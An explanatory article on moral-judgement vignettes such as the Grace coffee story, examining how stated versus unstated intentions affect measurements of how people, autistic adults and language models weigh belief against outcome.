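# Stated and unstated intentions in moral-judgement tests of language models

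## Intention, belief and outcome in moral-judgement stories

A moral-judgement vignette is a short story, often about a hundred words long, in which one person does something that may harm another. Psychologists ask readers to judge the act or the person morally, and they change details of the story to find out which ones affect the judgement. Much of this work varies what the person in the story believed or wanted and what happened as a result. In the early 2020s researchers began giving such stories to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Whether a model's answers are evidence that it understands intentions depends on how psychologists constructed the stories.

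### The coffee story

One widely used vignette, about a woman named Grace, has four versions. Young and Waytz (2013) print two of them in *Mind attribution is for morality*, and *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, a study that used a German translation, sets out all four. They share the same opening, slightly condensed here. Grace and a co-worker are touring a chemical factory. Grace stops to pour coffee for them both, and a container of white powder is near the coffee. The story then continues in one of four ways.

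- No harm: the powder is sugar, and Grace thinks it is sugar. She spoons some into her co-worker's cup. The co-worker drinks the coffee and is fine.
- Accidental harm: the powder is poison, but the container carries the label "sugar", so Grace thinks it is sugar. She spoons some into her co-worker's cup. The co-worker drinks the coffee and dies.
- Attempted harm: the powder is sugar, but the container carries the label "toxic", so Grace thinks it is toxic. She spoons some into her co-worker's cup and takes none herself. The co-worker drinks the coffee and is fine.
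- Intentional harm: the powder is poison, and Grace knows it. She spoons some into her co-worker's cup. The co-worker drinks the coffee and dies.

For *The neural basis of belief encoding and integration in moral judgment*, Young and Saxe (2008) wrote 48 scenarios on this plan, with interchangeable parts and an average of 86 words per story. They showed each story in four six-second segments. The first gives the background, which is the same in every version. One of the next two foreshadows the outcome (the powder is sugar, or it is poison), and the other gives the agent's belief. The last gives the act and its result. The belief always has its own segment, and in half of the variations it comes before the foreshadowing.

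The same structure appears in stories with quite different plots. In a scenario from *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms*, Matilda walks past a swimming pool as a child is about to dive into the shallow end. A label on the pool has led her to believe it is the deep end. She says nothing, and the child breaks his neck.

### Why the mismatched versions matter

In the four versions, Grace believes the powder is either harmless or harmful, and the co-worker either lives or dies. Psychologists call this a two-by-two design and each combination of belief and outcome a cell. In *The neural basis of the interaction*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) frame the issue behind the design as whether criminality rests on causing harm or on acting in the belief that one will cause it.

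The no-harm and intentional-harm cells do not distinguish a judge who looks only at whether somebody died from one who looks only at what Grace thought, because belief and outcome support the same verdict in each cell. Both judges will condemn Grace for intentional harm and clear her when there is no harm. They disagree over accidental harm, where Grace meant well but her co-worker died, and over attempted harm, where she meant to poison someone and failed.

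Young and Saxe (2009), in *Innocent intentions*, presented 24 scenarios of this kind to 15 adults aged 18 to 22. Each participant saw one version of each scenario and rated how much blame the agent deserved, from 1 (none) to 4 (a lot). The mean ratings were as follows.

| | Nobody comes to harm | Someone comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent believes the act is harmless | No harm: 1.5 | Accidental harm: 2.1 |
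| Agent believes the act is harmful | Attempted harm: 2.9 | Intentional harm: 3.7 |

If a harmful belief adds *b* to the blame and a harmful outcome independently adds *o*, then intentional harm differs from no harm by *b* + *o*, which here is 3.7 − 1.5 = 2.2. That difference alone can't show how much of the blame comes from belief and how much from outcome. Attempted harm differs from accidental harm by *b* − *o*, or 2.9 − 2.1 = 0.8. Solving the two equations gives *b* = 1.5 and *o* = 0.7, so belief moved these readers' blame about twice as far as outcome did. Adding the two effects is a fair assumption for these data because Young and Saxe found no interaction between belief and outcome, although fifteen people are too few to rule out a small one.

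The matched cells, no harm and intentional harm, can also fail to show differences between groups of people. Baez, Herrera and colleagues (2018), in *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, compared 35 adolescents who had grown up in institutions with 22 who had grown up with their biological families. The institutionalised adolescents found accidental harm less permissible than the comparison group did, but the groups did not differ reliably on no harm, attempted harm or intentional harm. The institutionalised adolescents also ranked accidental harm as worse than attempted harm, while the comparison group ranked attempted harm as worse. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports emotional responses, also rank accidental harm as worse, but Young and Waytz report that this is because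 these patients judge attempted harm leniently. It therefore helps to look at judgements of accidental and attempted harm separately, as well as at the gap between them.

One complication in the design is that Grace's belief is false in the accidental-harm and attempted-harm versions but true in the no-harm and intentional-harm versions. So when readers blame her more for accidental harm than for no harm, they may be reacting to the death, or they may think she should have checked the powder. Young and Tsoi (2013), in *When Mental States Matter, When They Don't*, describe an experiment that separates these explanations. Mrs Smith makes a peanut butter sandwich for a neighbour's child, who she thinks is allergic to almonds but is actually allergic to peanuts. In one version the child eats it and dies. In another, Mrs Smith's husband eats it first and nobody is harmed. Participants blamed her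 nearly as much in the harmless version as in the fatal one, and far less in a version where she was right about the allergy. Some of what looks like the effect of a bad outcome is therefore a judgement about the agent's mind, particularly about whether her mistake was reasonable.

### Belief, intention, desire and motive

Researchers use several words for Grace's mental states and do not always distinguish between them. The outcome is what actually happens to the co-worker, and it is the easiest to define because it is not a mental state. Her belief is what she takes to be true, here that the powder is sugar or that it is toxic. Her intention is what she is trying to do by spooning the powder into the cup, either sweeten the coffee or poison the co-worker.

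The coffee story states Grace's belief but has no sentence such as "Grace wanted to poison her co-worker". Readers can easily infer her intention, since a person who spoons what she thinks is poison into a colleague's cup, and none into her own, could hardly have any other purpose. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, which used 64 vignettes with the same four cells, similarly describes its materials as telling the reader the agent's belief and action, from which the reader can infer whether the agent meant harm. The term "stated intent" here covers both stories that name the agent's aim and stories, like the coffee story, that give a belief from which the aim follows directly.

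Inferring intention from belief is safer in some stories than in others. In one version of the swimming-pool scenario, Matilda correctly believes that the child is diving into the shallow end, and walks on. She knows that he will be hurt, but her belief does not show whether she is trying to get him hurt or merely cannot be bothered to shout. The two-by-two design still puts her in the same cell as Grace the poisoner.

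A desire is what a person would like to happen, whether or not she acts to bring it about. Grace could want her co-worker dead and still spoon in what she believes is sugar. Young and Waytz describe an experiment by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley in which only the desire changes. Hijackers threaten to kill everyone unless a man named Bill shoots his friend Frank, who has been having an affair with Bill's wife. In both versions, Bill shoots Frank knowing that it will kill him. In one he wants Frank dead, and in the other he has forgiven Frank and is horrified. Participants held Bill more responsible and judged the killing more wrong when he wanted Frank dead, although he would have shot Frank either way because of the threat.

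A motive is the reason behind an intention. Grace might want to poison her co-worker to get the co-worker's job, or to take revenge. The coffee story gives no motive, and some researchers leave motives out on purpose. In the 64 vignettes of *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, the agent never gains from harming or sparing the victim, and the relationship between them is left undefined. This keeps differences in motive from affecting the comparison, but it also makes the stories odd, because people try to kill others for no stated reason.

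### Four ways to ask for a verdict

The answer depends on which question follows the story. Researchers have asked whether the act was wrong, whether it was permissible, and how much blame or punishment the agent deserves. In a review of the field, Malle (2021) notes that researchers have used "moral judgement" to mean many different things, and separates four classes of it.

Wrongness and permissibility questions are about the act, and the reader judges whether Grace should have done what she did, given what she knew. Permissibility scales often run the opposite way from blame scales, so a high number is a favourable judgement. Young and Saxe's 2008 experiment used only three points, from 1 (forbidden) to 3 (permissible), because the fourth button on the response box was broken. Blame questions are about the person and what we hold against her. Punishment questions add the issue of what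 should now happen to her.

Mental states matter for all of these judgements, but to different degrees. Drawing on experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, Young and Waytz report that the agent's belief about whether she would cause harm was the dominant factor in every kind of verdict, followed by her desire to cause harm. Belief outweighed outcome most when participants judged whether the act was permissible or what sort of character the agent had. Outcome had more influence on punishment than on those two judgements. Tsoi and Young (2018), in *Moral reasoning*, draw a sharper contrast, saying that people consider the outcome when they judge punishment but not when they judge wrongness. Young and Tsoi say that outcomes play an important part in judgements of blame, as they do in judgements of punishment.

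So a reader can consistently believe that Grace did nothing wrong in the accidental-harm version and that she still deserves some blame for the death. A permissibility rating from one study and a blame rating from another measure different things. A researcher who asks a language model about blame and compares its answers with human ratings of permissibility may find a difference caused only by the question's wording.

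### From human readers to language models

Vignettes written for people are easy to reuse with language models because they are already text. A researcher can enter the story unchanged, add the question and the scale, and compare the model's rating with ratings that psychologists have already published. But Young and Saxe made the full text of many of their scenarios available online, so a model's training data may include the coffee story and articles that explain how people usually answer it.

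The larger difficulty is validity. A test item is valid for a claim if the answer would change when the thing the claim is about is removed. The same item can therefore be valid for one claim but not for another.

If a model rates attempted harm as worse than accidental harm, as most people do, the result could be taken to support either of two claims. The first is that the agent's mental state affects the model's verdicts. The coffee story is a good test of this, because a researcher can change the belief, keep the outcome fixed and see whether the rating changes. "Weighing" here means how far an intention, once identified, changes the verdict. The second claim is that the model can work out what people intend from what they do, which is called "intention reading" here. The coffee story is a poor test of this ability, because the text states that Grace thinks the powder is toxic, and a system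 that only responded to the word "toxic" after the word "thinks" could give the same rating.

A bad verdict is as hard to interpret as a good one. By the age of five, children reliably pass false-belief tests, in which they must say where a person will look for an object that someone has moved without the person's knowledge. Yet, as Young and Saxe recount from Jean Piaget's work, five-year-olds judge a man who accidentally misdirects a traveller to be worse than a man who tries to mislead a traveller but gives the right directions by mistake. Young and Saxe explain this gap by distinguishing between encoding a belief and integrating it with the outcome. A child, an adult or a model may encode the belief correctly but fail to integrate it, and the verdict alone does not show which process failed.

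Stating the belief makes sense in studies of how readers weigh belief against outcome, because every reader then starts from the same belief. In ordinary life, as Young and Saxe (2009) observe in *An fMRI Investigation of Spontaneous Mental State Inference for Moral Judgment*, people very rarely have direct access to the contents of other minds and usually see only an act's outcome. The coffee story could come closer to that situation if its author cut the sentence about what Grace thinks, so that readers had to infer her belief from the label, the spoon and the cup she kept free of powder for herself. Most of the research described so far includes such a sentence. What does a researcher measure when a person or a language model gives a sensible verdict on a story that states the agent's intention, or a belief that reveals it?

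## Why intention-outcome studies state the intention

When a story states the agent's intention, a sensible verdict mainly shows how much weight the reader gives that intention. Psychologists state the intention as an experimental control, a feature they hold constant so that it can't explain the differences they find.

Suppose the story omits both the label on the powder and the sentence about what Grace thinks. One reader notices that Grace puts powder in her co-worker's cup and none in her own, suspects poison and condemns her. Another reader sees nothing wrong, assuming that the powder is sugar and that Grace takes her coffee without it. Their ratings differ widely, although they may agree completely on how bad it is to try to poison a colleague. If the story had stated that Grace thought the powder was toxic, they might have given the same rating.

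### What guessing does to the measurements

A simple model shows how large this problem can be. Suppose higher ratings mean stronger condemnation. Let *w* be the number of points that a harmful intention adds once the reader has identified it, and *v* the number that a harmful outcome adds. Let *a* be the chance that the reader identifies the intention correctly, averaged over equal numbers of stories with harmful and harmless intentions.

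To measure the effect of intention, a researcher subtracts the average rating of the harmless-intention stories from the average rating of the harmful-intention stories. When the intention is harmful, the reader recognises it with probability *a*, so it adds *wa* points on average. When the intention is harmless, the reader wrongly perceives harm with probability 1 − *a*, which adds *w*(1 − *a*) points. The measured effect is the difference between the two:

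*wa* − *w*(1 − *a*) = *w*(2*a* − 1)

If the story states the intention and every reader understands it, *a* is 1 and the measured effect is *w*. If readers can only guess the intention, *a* is 0.5 and the measured effect is zero, however much they care about intentions.

Between these extremes the result is ambiguous. A reader with *w* = 4 and *a* = 0.75 produces a measured effect of 4 × 0.5 = 2, and a reader with *w* = 2 and *a* = 1 also produces 2 × 1 = 2. The first reader weighs bad intentions twice as heavily as the second but misreads one story in four. The same would be true of two language models. Stating the intention fixes *a*, so the researcher can solve for *w*. On that assumption, the 1.5 points that a harmful belief added to blame in Young and Saxe's 2009 ratings is an estimate of *w*.

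Hiding the intention also distorts the measured effect of outcome, because readers who don't know what Grace wanted will treat the outcome as evidence about it. A dead co-worker makes her look more like a poisoner than a healthy one does. Let *d* be the amount by which a harmful outcome raises the chance that the reader perceives a harmful intention. The outcome then adds *v* points directly, and it adds a further *w* points on the extra share *d* of occasions when it makes the reader suspect Grace. The measured effect of outcome is

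*v* + *wd*

With *v* = 1, *w* = 4 and *d* = 0.25, this comes to 1 + 1 = 2, so half of the apparent concern about the outcome is concern about intention. A reader with the same *w* and *d* who gave outcomes no weight would still appear to give them a weight of 1.

The table below shows both distortions at once for a reader with *w* = 4 and *v* = 1 who gives a rating of 1 when nothing seems wrong. In the unstated version, *a* is 0.75 and *d* is 0.25.

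| Story | Rating when the intention is stated | Chance of perceiving a harmful intention when it is unstated | Average rating when the intention is unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 1 | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Accidental harm | 2 | 37.5% | 3.5 |
| Attempted harm | 5 | 62.5% | 3.5 |
| Intentional harm | 6 | 87.5% | 5.5 |

This reader gives intention four times the weight of outcome. A researcher who had only the ratings for cases with unstated intentions would conclude that the reader weighs the two equally and sees no moral difference between accidental and attempted harm.

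There is good reason to think *d* is sometimes above zero. *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals* (2025) describes a robust tendency for people to see an action as intentional more often when its outcome is bad than when it is good. We can't infer from this how large *d* would be for a story about coffee. Using outcomes as evidence of intention isn't necessarily a mistake, since people who try to cause harm often succeed. It is a problem only for a researcher who wants to measure *v*.

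The formulas make strong assumptions. They assume that a reader either perceives a harmful intention or doesn't, with no half-formed suspicions. They assume that *w* is the same whether the reader was told the intention or inferred it, although a cautious reader might judge someone less harshly when the harmful intention is only probable. They also assume that the effects of intention and outcome add together and that the rating scale is wide enough to register both. When applied to a group's average, they further assume that readers who are better at identifying intentions don't also care about them more.

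Stating the agent's belief works as a control only if readers notice, remember and accept it. Even then, they may blame the agent for a careless mistake, as in the peanut butter sandwich story.

### Taking in a belief and using it

Stating the belief also lets the researcher know when the reader learns it. Young and Saxe relied on this in 2008 when they looked for separate signs of encoding a belief and integrating it with the outcome. Seventeen Harvard undergraduates read the four-segment stories in a scanner that measured brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Because the belief had its own six-second segment, Young and Saxe could compare activity during that segment with activity afterwards, when participants read about the act and its result. If participants had inferred the belief from scattered clues, the researchers could not have known when they did so.

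The main region of interest was the right temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the brain's right side, which earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's beliefs. Young and Saxe located it in individual participants using separate stories with no moral content. During the two middle segments, its response averaged 0.47% above the resting level when the text described a belief and 0.40% when the text foreshadowed the outcome. The response did not differ detectably between harmful and harmless beliefs. Young and Saxe took this as a sign of encoding, since the region responded to the presence of a belief before participants had enough information to judge anyone.

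The final segment contained no new information about beliefs, but the region was still active. When participants had read the belief just before this segment, activity depended on the combination of belief and outcome. It was highest for attempted harm, at 0.74%, compared with 0.51% for accidental harm, 0.41% for intentional harm and 0.32% for no harm. Young and Saxe suggest that judgements of attempted harm depend most on belief because, with no injury to condemn, people can judge only what the agent thought she was doing.

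The evidence for integration is less consistent than the evidence for encoding. When the belief came earlier in the story, before the foreshadowing, the pattern disappeared and the region responded more to harmless outcomes than to harmful ones. The order had no reliable effect on participants' permissibility ratings. Young and Saxe suggest that people double-check a belief more often if they read it a while ago, but they didn't test this independently. The same brain region was active at both stages. The scans therefore support a difference in timing, but they don't show that a person can encode a belief and then fail to use it. Showing that requires people who encode beliefs without using them, as five-year-olds seem to.

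### Autistic adults who understand false beliefs

In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) looked for such a split in 13 autistic adults with an average IQ of 120. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Many autistic adults find this hard in daily life but do well on laboratory tests of it.

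Each participant first took a false-belief test. They had ten seconds to read each of 24 short stories, then chose between two answers to a question. Half of the stories were about someone with a false belief, and the rest were about an inaccurate photograph or drawing, which calls for similar reasoning but doesn't involve a mind. Overall, participants answered 93% of the belief questions and 86% of the picture questions correctly. The autistic adults did not differ reliably from 13 comparison adults in accuracy or speed.

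The same autistic adults and a new comparison group of 15 then judged 24 moral stories, six each of no harm, accidental harm, attempted harm and intentional harm. They rated each act from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). Each story stated what the agent believed, and its full text stayed on the screen while participants answered, so they didn't have to remember it.

When the agent meant no harm, the comparison group rated permissibility at 5.54 on average and the autistic group at 4.59. Moran and colleagues traced this gap to accidental harm, which the autistic adults judged less permissible than the comparison group did. The groups did not differ reliably on the other three kinds of story. The comparison group clearly rated attempted harm as less permissible than accidental harm, but the autistic group did not reliably rate the two differently.

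Moran and colleagues conclude that autistic adults have difficulty integrating mental states into moral judgement and so rely too much on the outcome. Because the stories stated the agent's belief and the groups scored similarly on the false-belief test, it is harder to argue that the autistic adults simply misread the agent. That would have been the obvious explanation if the belief had been left unstated, since misreading alone can make accidental and attempted harm look equally bad, as the table above shows. Moran and colleagues also point out that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, who were lenient about attempted harm, had judged the same scenarios. Since each group has trouble with a different kind of story, accidental harm is probably not just the hardest kind to judge.

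But a reduced weight on intention doesn't fit the ratings very well. In the additive model, a smaller *w* would make the autistic adults more lenient about attempted harm, and they weren't reliably more lenient. A larger *v* would make them harsher about accidental harm and not change their ratings of attempted harm, which is closer to what happened. It should also make them harsher about intentional harm, but those ratings may already have been too near the bottom of the scale to drop much. The results could therefore reflect a stronger reaction to the death as easily as a weaker use of the belief.

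Moran and colleagues also didn't ask participants whether the agent in each moral story had meant any harm. The false-belief test used different stories, so it can't confirm that *a* was close to 1 in the moral ones. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, support the theory-of-mind explanation, but one finding in their review complicates it. In a study by Marine Buon and colleagues, autistic adults judged accidental harm to be more punishable and more intentional than other adults did. If something similar happened in Moran's experiment, only part of the gap comes from how the autistic adults used the agent's intention, and the rest comes from what they thought that intention was.

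*Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* argues that autistic people of normal intelligence probably pass false-belief tests by using verbal strategies to compensate for a lasting difficulty. Moran and colleagues also consider this possibility. A strategy that works when a question has one right answer may not help when someone must weigh an innocent belief against a terrible outcome.

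*Integrating intention and context* (Baez, Rattazzi and colleagues, 2012) is the most direct challenge because it did not find the difference. The experiment compared 15 adults with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis then used for autistic people without an early language delay, with 15 other adults on 24 scenarios of the same four kinds. The two groups did not differ reliably on any kind of scenario, including accidental harm. But the adults with Asperger syndrome did much worse on a faux pas test, where participants must notice that a character has said something awkward without meaning to.

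Baez and colleagues think the moral stories were manageable because they stated the intention, the outcome and the context. Participants could then judge them by applying an abstract rule, such as that an act is forbidden if the agent meant to cause harm and did. In the faux pas test, participants had to work out what the speaker knew. On this account, the control worked as intended, because it removed the part of the task that the adults with Asperger syndrome found difficult.

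That doesn't explain why Moran and colleagues got a different result, since their stories stated the belief just as plainly. Baez and colleagues suggest that some of Moran's participants had a history of language delay, which could have affected how they handled the text. This is possible, but the autistic group's high IQ and good performance on the written false-belief test count against a general reading problem. It is also quite possible that the results differ by chance. With 13 to 15 people in each group, a study can easily miss a moderate difference, or it can exaggerate one. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* concludes in its overview that autistic people do judge accidental harm more harshly, and notes Baez's result as an exception.

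In *The Understanding of Wrongfulness by Autistic Individuals in the Criminal Justice System* (2025), 55 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults read about criminal behaviour and explained why it was or wasn't wrong. Some scenarios included information about intent and harm, and others left it out. The autistic participants' explanations scored lower overall for what they said about intent and harm, but the gap between the groups was smaller when the scenario included information about harm. The scores measured the reasons people gave, so they don't show whether the extra information would have changed a permissibility rating.

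### Main effects and interactions

Researchers usually report two-by-two studies as main effects and interactions. The conclusions of a 2018 study of institutionalised adolescents by Baez and colleagues, for example, depend on telling these apart. The adolescents lived in a residential centre in Cali, Colombia, which they had entered at an average age of ten. They and a comparison group rated 24 scenarios from 1 (totally forbidden) to 7 (totally permissible).

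A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across the levels of the other. Intention and outcome both had clear main effects on the adolescents' ratings. On average, the adolescents rated acts with harmless intentions as more permissible than acts with harmful ones, and the same was true of outcomes. The *F* statistic, which is larger when the difference between conditions is large compared with the unexplained variation in the ratings, was 174 for intention and 103 for outcome.

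An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Baez and colleagues found one between intention and outcome, with an *F* of 24, and explain it by saying that participants judged accidental harm more permissible than intentional harm. That comparison doesn't demonstrate an interaction, because accidental and intentional harm differ only in the agent's intention, and they would be judged differently even if the effects of intention and outcome simply added together. To show an interaction, one has to compare the effect of intention when harm occurs with its effect when no harm occurs.

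The ratings in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2015) illustrate the arithmetic clearly. In the study, 54 college students rated the same four kinds of story from 1 (permissible) to 10 (forbidden), before and after mild electrical brain stimulation. The table gives the average ratings before stimulation.

| | Harmless outcome | Harmful outcome | Effect of outcome |
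|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless belief | 2.20 | 6.59 | 4.39 |
| Harmful belief | 7.86 | 9.65 | 1.79 |
| Effect of belief | 5.66 | 3.06 | |

The main effect of belief is 4.36 points, the average of 5.66 and 3.06. A harmful outcome added 4.39 points of condemnation when the agent had meant well, but only 1.79 when she had meant harm. The average of these two figures, 3.09 points, is the main effect of outcome, and the difference between them, 2.60 points, is the interaction.

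Some or all of the interaction could come from the rating scale, which stops at 10, rather than from people caring less about outcomes once they know the agent is malicious. Intentional harm already averaged 9.65, and adding another 4.39 points to the 7.86 that students gave attempted harm would have required a rating above 12. Ye and colleagues also showed each student all four versions of every story, which may have encouraged students to exaggerate the contrasts between them.

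The statistical method can also affect the result. Most analyses assume that the step from 2 to 3 on a rating scale is as large as the step from 8 to 9. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) revisits an experiment that had found no reliable interaction between intent and the type of moral violation. The interaction became significant under a model that treats ratings as ordered categories, without assuming equal steps. A researcher who reports an interaction between intention and outcome, or the lack of one, should therefore check whether the finding holds under a different method.

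Unstated intentions would make interactions even harder to interpret. Suppose a bad outcome makes readers suspicious of an agent whose intention was harmless but unclear, but doesn't change their view of the intention of an obviously malicious agent. The measured effect of outcome would then be larger for harmless intentions, and the results would show an interaction even if every reader just added the weight of the intention to the weight of the outcome.

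For the institutionalised adolescents, the important interaction was between intention and group (*F* = 18), meaning that intention affected the two groups' ratings by different amounts. Separate comparisons showed that the groups differed in their ratings of accidental harm, and this difference remained after Baez and colleagues adjusted for executive function, which includes working memory and impulse control. Moran and colleagues found the same interaction in their autistic and comparison adults.

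Both papers describe the difference between groups as specific to accidental harm, but their results leave this uncertain. If two groups differed by two points on accidental harm and not at all on the other stories, the effects of intention and outcome would each differ between the groups by one point. Both papers report a group difference in the effect of intention, but neither reports one in the effect of outcome. The groups may therefore also differ by smaller amounts on the other stories, which samples of this size could easily miss.

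Baez and colleagues also gave the adolescents a task that did not state the intention. The adolescents watched 11 short sequences of three pictures in which one person hurt another on purpose or by accident, or did nothing harmful, and then said whether the act was deliberate and how much punishment it deserved. The institutionalised adolescents were worse at telling accidents from deliberate acts, and they wanted more punishment for accidents. Adjusting for executive function removed the first difference but not the second. In this task, a severe punishment for an accident could mean that the adolescent thought it was deliberate, or that he knew it was an accident and wanted to punish it anyway. Baez and colleagues could examine these possibilities separately only because they had asked whether the act was deliberate.

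## When a story requires its reader to infer the intention

A narrator might say that Grace wants to poison her co-worker, or might mention only a label on the powder and a grievance from that morning. Many published stories fall between stating the agent's intention and giving no clue to it, so it makes sense to treat "stated" and "unstated" as two ends of a scale.

### Five versions of the coffee story

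The versions below all share the original opening. In each one, the powder is poison, but the co-worker leaves to take a phone call before drinking any coffee and is unharmed. Because nobody dies, readers can't use a death as a hint about the intention.

1. The narrator states the aim. "Grace wants to poison her co-worker. She spoons some of the powder into the co-worker's cup."
2. The narrator states only the belief. "Grace thinks the powder is toxic. She spoons some into the co-worker's cup."
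3. A verb gives the aim away. "Grace poisons her co-worker's coffee with the powder."
4. The narrator gives only evidence. "The label on the container says 'toxic' and faces Grace. That morning the co-worker took the credit for a project that Grace had done alone. Grace spoons some of the powder into the co-worker's cup and none into her own."
5. The evidence settles nothing. "The label on the container faces the wall. That morning the co-worker took the credit for a project that Grace had done alone. Grace spoons some of the powder into the co-worker's cup."

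In version 1, the reader only has to remember what the narrator said. In version 2, the reader has to make a small inference from the character's belief to their aim, as in the original coffee story and many other classic items. The inference is sometimes larger, as in the story of Matilda at the swimming pool.

Version 3 doesn't mention what Grace thinks or wants, but "poisons" strongly suggests a purpose. It doesn't guarantee one, since a cook can poison guests by accident with bad mussels. "Murders" and "tricks" do imply intention, so a verb can reveal more about intention than a stated belief does. Some benchmarks for language models avoid mental-state verbs such as "thinks" and "wants", but this does little to hide the intention if a verb like "murders" remains.

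In version 4, the reader has to infer Grace's intention by connecting the label, the grievance and the cup she keeps free of powder. If the narrator added only that Grace reads the label, readers would know what she believes, and the story would be much like version 2 again.

The text of version 5 doesn't settle what the intention was, so the only correct answer is to say that. If a researcher offers only "to sweeten the coffee" and "to poison the co-worker" as answers, the reader will still pick one, but the choice will show what the reader assumes about people in general.

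### What the narrator says and what the agent says

By convention, readers of a vignette accept what the narrator tells them. If the narrator states that Grace thinks the powder is sugar, then she does, and a reader who doubts it has misunderstood the task. But if the co-worker drinks the coffee and dies, and the narrator reports that Grace told the police she thought the powder was sugar, the reader knows only that she said so. Grace would say this if she were innocent, and probably also if she were guilty, so her claim is weak evidence. A confession would be much stronger, because innocent people rarely confess to poisoning their colleagues. An agent's statement about her own mind is therefore evidence from which the reader must infer her intention, like the label and the grievance in version 4, even when it has the same wording as a narrator's statement.

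Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, tested whether this difference affects readers. They used a story from 1989 about Peter Garmess, who comes home early and hears noises upstairs, although he knows his wife and daughter are away. He fetches a weapon, opens his daughter's bedroom door, sees a shadow move and attacks, killing a man named Lawrence Drake. In earlier studies, the story presented these events as Garmess's own account. Nobes and colleagues gave that version to half of their 300 participants and gave the other half a version in which the narrator states the events as fact. They also varied whether Garmess used a baseball bat or a gun.

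Overall, whether the account came from Garmess or the narrator made no reliable difference, though it may have changed how much the weapon mattered. When the narrator stated the facts, participants rated the gun as more wrong than the bat, at 6.32 against 4.25 on a scale from 0 to 10. When the account came from Garmess, the ratings were closer, at 5.62 and 5.04. Across wrongness, blame and punishment together, this pattern was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = .076).

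Nobes and colleagues suggest that many participants doubted Garmess and suspected him of making excuses for reckless behaviour. That would explain why he looked worse with the bat when he told the story himself. It doesn't explain why he looked slightly better with the gun, because a reader who thinks a man is lying about a killing should judge him more harshly whichever weapon he used. The experiment is a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of statement, but it is weak evidence about how readers respond to them.

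### When a story is a test of inference

Intentions are hard to infer because a single act has many effects. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, in *Presumed Innocent?*, give the example of a student who raises a hand to answer a question. The movement may also catch a classmate's eye, create a small breeze and hit somebody who has just stood up. Onlookers immediately assume that the student wanted to answer, although what they saw is also consistent with wanting to hit that person.

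For a story to test whether a reader can infer an intention, it should meet three conditions.

- Without the clue, at least two intentions fit the text.
- The clue favours one of them.
- The outcome alone does not settle which one is right.

The clue must also be evidence of what the agent wants or thinks, not a direct statement of it. Otherwise "Grace thinks the powder is toxic" would count as a clue, and version 2 would qualify as a story that requires its reader to infer the intention.

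Version 4 meets these conditions. Without the label, the grievance and the detail about Grace's own cup, she could be sweetening the coffee or poisoning it. Those details favour poisoning, and the co-worker's escape is compatible with both. The story would fail if the container were a packet of rat poison that Grace had brought from home, because hardly any innocent purpose would fit. A set of stories also fails if the victim dies whenever, and only when, the agent means harm, because a reader who looks only at outcomes will get every answer right.

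The second condition is less simple than it looks, because a clue can point towards an intention without making it the likelier one. Bayes' rule shows why. It says that the odds of a harmful intention after a clue equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the clue is if the intention is harmful than if it is innocent:

odds after = odds before × P(clue | harmful) / P(clue | innocent)

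Suppose a reader starts by assuming a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that somebody spooning powder into a colleague's cup means harm. If a grievance is three times as likely when the person means harm, learning of one raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%, so an innocent purpose is still the better guess. If a visible "toxic" label is 20 times as likely when the person means harm, seeing it as well raises the odds to 60 to 9, or 87%. These numbers are invented, and multiplying the ratios assumes that the two clues are independent, but the example shows that the correct answer depends on what the reader assumed before seeing any clue.

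A clue can also lead readers to infer the intention for the wrong reason. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mark Alicke in which people judged a driver who caused an accident while speeding home. They attributed worse mental states to him, such as recklessness, if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, although his driving and the accident were the same. Similarly, if Grace had stolen the credit, readers might suspect her of poisoning simply because she seemed unpleasant. In version 4 the co-worker steals it instead, which gives Grace a motive without making her look like a bad person.

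### The presumption of good intentions

Levine and colleagues used a version of the trolley problem to test what readers assume when a story gives no clue to a character's intention. A train is heading for five people. Hank throws a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. He could have been trying to save the five or to kill the one.

Levine and colleagues told some participants nothing about Hank's aim, told others that he meant to save the five, and told the rest that he meant to kill the one. They asked whether throwing the switch was permissible and had participants choose either saving or killing as Hank's reason for doing it. In a second experiment they swapped the numbers, so that the man at the switch saved one person and killed five. The table shows the results from 169 people in the first experiment and 165 in the second.

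| | Told nothing about the aim | Told the aim was to save | Told the aim was to kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five saved, one killed: chose "to save" | 98% | 98% | 33% |
| Five saved, one killed: judged it permissible | 72% | 78% | 49% |
| One saved, five killed: chose "to save" | 95% | 98% | 18% |
| One saved, five killed: judged it permissible | 30% | 35% | 18% |

Participants who knew nothing about the agent's aim answered almost exactly like those who had learned it was good. Levine and colleagues call this a good intention prior, meaning that when an act has both good and bad effects, people presume the agent wanted the good ones until they learn otherwise.

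In the first experiment, participants may have inferred a good intention from the numbers, since a man who wanted people dead would have left the switch alone and let five die. The second experiment swapped the numbers so that the same reasoning would suggest he wanted to kill, yet 95% still chose the good intention. Most of them also judged the act impermissible, so they weren't choosing the good intention just because they approved of what he did.

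The presumption appears early in life. In a third experiment, children aged roughly three to six heard about a girl who puts up a gate to stop a squirrel from eating five children's cookies. The squirrel eats another child's cookie instead. When the children weren't told what the girl wanted, 66% said she hadn't made that child sad on purpose. The figure was 60% when they were told she wanted to save the five cookies, and 14% when they were told she wanted the squirrel to eat the one cookie.

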